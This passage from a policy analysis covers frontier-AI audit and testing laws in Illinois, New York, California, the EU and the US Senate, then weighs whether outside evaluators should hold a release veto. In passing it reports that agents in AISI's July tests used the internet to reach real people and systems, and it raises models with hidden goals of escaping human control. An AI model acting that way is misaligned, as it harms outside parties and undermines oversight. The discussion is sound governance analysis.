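Illinois goes furthest among the American states by requiring an annual independent audit. Its law is modelled largely on California's and New York's, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither of those requires such an audit. New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement. Negotiators removed it after heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees the Illinois audit as a possible next phase of regulation, in which companies must describe their safety processes and also show that they work.

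The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that make the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

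The audit covers whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, not whether a particular model is safe to release. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The auditor can recommend better ways of complying, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to reply. Because the audit is yearly and isn't tied to release dates, a developer could also release several models between audits.

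Even so, developers could take on a legal duty to respond to evaluators. From 2028 large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, which have to explain how they use outside evaluators. If a developer promised in its framework to answer every recommendation before launch, the promise would probably be legally binding. California already fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, so the same promise could be enforceable there sooner. The developer could later remove the promise, but in Illinois it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

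In Europe, the safety chapter of the code of practice commits signatories to using "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The European Commission can apply more pressure than the evaluators can. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). An evaluator whose advice a developer has rejected could therefore have a lot of influence if its findings reached the Commission.

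Congress has not passed anything comparable. On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, and Warner said he would keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

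Cruz was also negotiating a different bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and that developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could put the Illinois audit at risk. The senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

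A legal right to test a model doesn't determine what happens after a bad result. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* analyses a federal bill that would make developers hand over their models for testing by the National Security Agency within 21 days. Developers wouldn't have to wait for the agency to finish its tests before release, and the bill has no procedure for disagreements about the results. The agency would have better access than most evaluators have now, but a developer could still release a model over its objections.

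British ministers have left open the possibility of compulsory testing before release. eWeek asks whether such a law should cover only the model or also the agent built from it, with tools, passwords and internet access. A law that covered only the model would miss much of what went wrong in AISI's July tests, where agents used the internet to reach real people and systems. Any such law would also need to require a response to the findings, since compulsory testing alone would not make anyone respond.

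### Whether evaluators should have a veto

A veto would remove the least likely step in the forecast, which is getting an executive to agree to a delay. Without a veto, a request for a delay that reaches an executive has perhaps a 15% chance of being accepted. The Pentagon's test office, for example, had much more success with test plans, which it could refuse to approve, than with production decisions.

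A veto also makes it clear who is responsible for a release, so the public knows whom to question after an accident. At present, a developer can say that outsiders tested its model, and the evaluators can say that the launch wasn't their decision.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a "release gate" in which regulators use independent evaluators' tests to decide whether to authorise a potentially dangerous model. If the tests didn't show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. Evaluators already make largely the same requests, but under this scheme the developer couldn't launch the model until it had met them.

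Opponents worry that a veto would make developers less candid. Engineers may tell an adviser about a flaw because they want help fixing it, but if the same conversation could stop a launch worth billions of dollars, their lawyers would want to attend. Supporters can reply that a regulator doesn't have to rely on goodwill, because the law can give it access to records and punish companies that mislead it. American nuclear plants have both a regulator that can shut them down and a confidential adviser, INPO, which still writes harsh reviews. This reply is good if the adviser and the regulator are separate bodies, but much weaker if METR or Apollo would hold the veto, since they can't demand documents and need the developer's invitation.

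A more serious objection is that measurement is still immature. AISI's staff didn't think the science could support a certificate of safety, and Cotra's account suggests that it still can't for loss of control. An evaluator with a veto might block a harmless model because of a badly designed test, or approve a dangerous one and give the developer an excuse. Officials may also become too cautious, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notices a useful product they delayed.

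Developers already make release decisions with the same poor measurements, and they profit from launching, so uncertainty doesn't show that they should have the final say. But it does favour limiting a veto to questions that a test can answer, such as whether a known attack still gets past a filter or whether the evaluators had the time and access they were promised. Tests can't yet establish whether a model has a hidden goal of escaping human control.

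Giving evaluators a veto would also increase the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A company has more reason to lobby, flatter or hire people who can stop its launch than people who can only criticise it. The industry has already fought a much weaker rule, the audit requirement that New York dropped. Politicians could also misuse the power to block a company they disliked or approve one they favoured.

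Advisory evaluators face capture too, since developers control their access and sometimes pay them. The usual protections are available for both. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating staff and making evaluators wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed. Requiring published reasons and allowing appeals to the courts, as in the Senate draft, would make political misuse harder. These protections reduce the danger but don't remove it, and rotating staff is hard when so few people have the necessary skills.

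The case for giving private evaluators a general veto is therefore weak for now. It is easier to defend giving a public regulator the narrower power to delay a model's release until outsiders have retested the fix for a serious weakness. The delay would have a fixed time limit so that a slow evaluator couldn't block the launch. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI would have had to delay GPT-5.5, until the retest was done or the time limit ran out.
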